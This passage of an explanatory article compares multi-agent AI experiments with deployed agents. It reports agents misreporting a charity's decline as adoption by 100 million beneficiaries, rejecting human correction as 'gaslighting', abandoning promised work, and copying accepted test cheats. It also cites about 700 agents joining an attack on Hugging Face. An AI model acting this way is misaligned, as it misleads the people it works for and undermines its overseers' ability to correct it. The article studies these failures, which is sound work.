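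Adam Binksmith, AI Digest's co-founder, told Shaastra that the Village is like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. Its models, goals and number of agents keep changing, so researchers can't tell what caused a particular failure as they could in a controlled experiment. The Village is useful because its agents deal with outsiders who never agreed to play a game.

In one project, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, possibly with an automated reply. The agents took the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and saved that interpretation in their memories. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

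The Village's memory system makes this kind of error likely. After every 40 actions, an agent records what it thinks is important in a memory file, which it condenses when it gets too long. This process can keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it, and other agents can then repeat the conclusion. Altera's agent with the imaginary bagel went wrong in the same way. This pattern has the clearest counterpart outside simulated societies, because real charities and prospective users received the false claims.

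Agents in the Village also get absorbed in procedure. When they planned a scavenger hunt for people, they expanded it within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, three datasets and an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating the process than making policy. The agents in Claude's town, which gained 32 new articles in fifteen days, may have had the same habit.

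Neglect also occurs in the Village, in a milder form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then stopped 80 minutes early, and the organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a similar fix by adding automatic recharging to CoordX World. But an idle agent in the Village only wastes time and can't starve, so the Village's long life is no evidence that a population like this would survive in Emergence World.

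### Owners, money and the missing threat of death

The experiments outside the towns leave out most of what makes a population collapse there:

| | Emergence World | Project Deal | AI Village | Shared-server test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failure costs an agent | It can die | Its owner gets a worse deal | It makes less progress | Rivals may lock it out |
| Resources | Credits that agents must earn from one another | Owners' belongings and $100 each | Computers and accounts from the organisers | One program on one machine |
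| Rules | Agents can amend the constitution | Anthropic set them | Organisers set them | Agents could negotiate a truce |
| People | None take part | Owners, silent during trading | Organisers and outsiders | None during the conflict |

Deployed agents may keep running after failures that would have killed them in a simulated town, as long as someone is willing to pay for their losses. The shop in Project Vend lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, but Anthropic followed up with a second phase. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes a Claude-run kiosk at the Wall Street Journal that started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Real money did not make these agents careful, but the losses fell on people who could decide whether to continue.

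Owners can also stop or correct an agent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person. But people can't check everything. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

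Agents also don't always accept correction. Agents in the Village once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting, and one later wrote a history that praised the group for trusting its own experience. Owners who rely on explaining the facts may need an agent's agreement, but those who can switch it off don't.

Courts constrain deployed agents less than one might expect. A cheated customer may be able to sue the person or company behind an agent, which no resident of Emergence World could do. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for models that make transactions for people didn't yet exist. The company noted in August that agents themselves enter a market with no reputation to lose.

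### What hasn't left the simulation

The claim that bad conduct spreads between agents is one of the few that someone has tried to check in ordinary work, and there the conduct didn't spread. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) responds to a Harvard preprint in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer added an approved cheat, code that passed a test without doing the work, to a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied the cheat, and none removed it. This makes a copying rate above about 1.5 per cent unlikely for this project, but it is little evidence about other models or tasks. Mawer attributes the difference from the preprint to the rules for accepting work, so agents may copy a cheat they see rewarded but ignore one that is simply present in the code.

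Newer models could bring other group effects. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own model family than for others. A mixed population might therefore split by model family, although the tests measured only how considerate the models appeared. Large groups of agents have already cooperated in real harm. *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites estimates that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

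Other central findings rest on simulations alone. Project Deal, Project Swap and the Village can't show whether a population of deployed agents would die out, because their agents don't need to earn a living. They also don't test whether fines deter agents, whether a town tips suddenly into disorder, or whether agents would expel a member to save the rest. Some of these questions may never arise in the same form, since a company that can't afford five agents will probably switch one off itself rather than have the agents vote.

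The models have changed as well. The first Emergence World towns ran on models from spring 2026 or earlier, one of which, Grok 4.1 Fast, is no longer available. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models, neither of which had been in those towns. In the shared-server test, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos 5 was enough to turn mostly forced or unresolved conflicts into truces. An operator choosing a model in December 2026 therefore can't rely on how the towns ranked models in the spring, even if the new agents will face much the same temptations.
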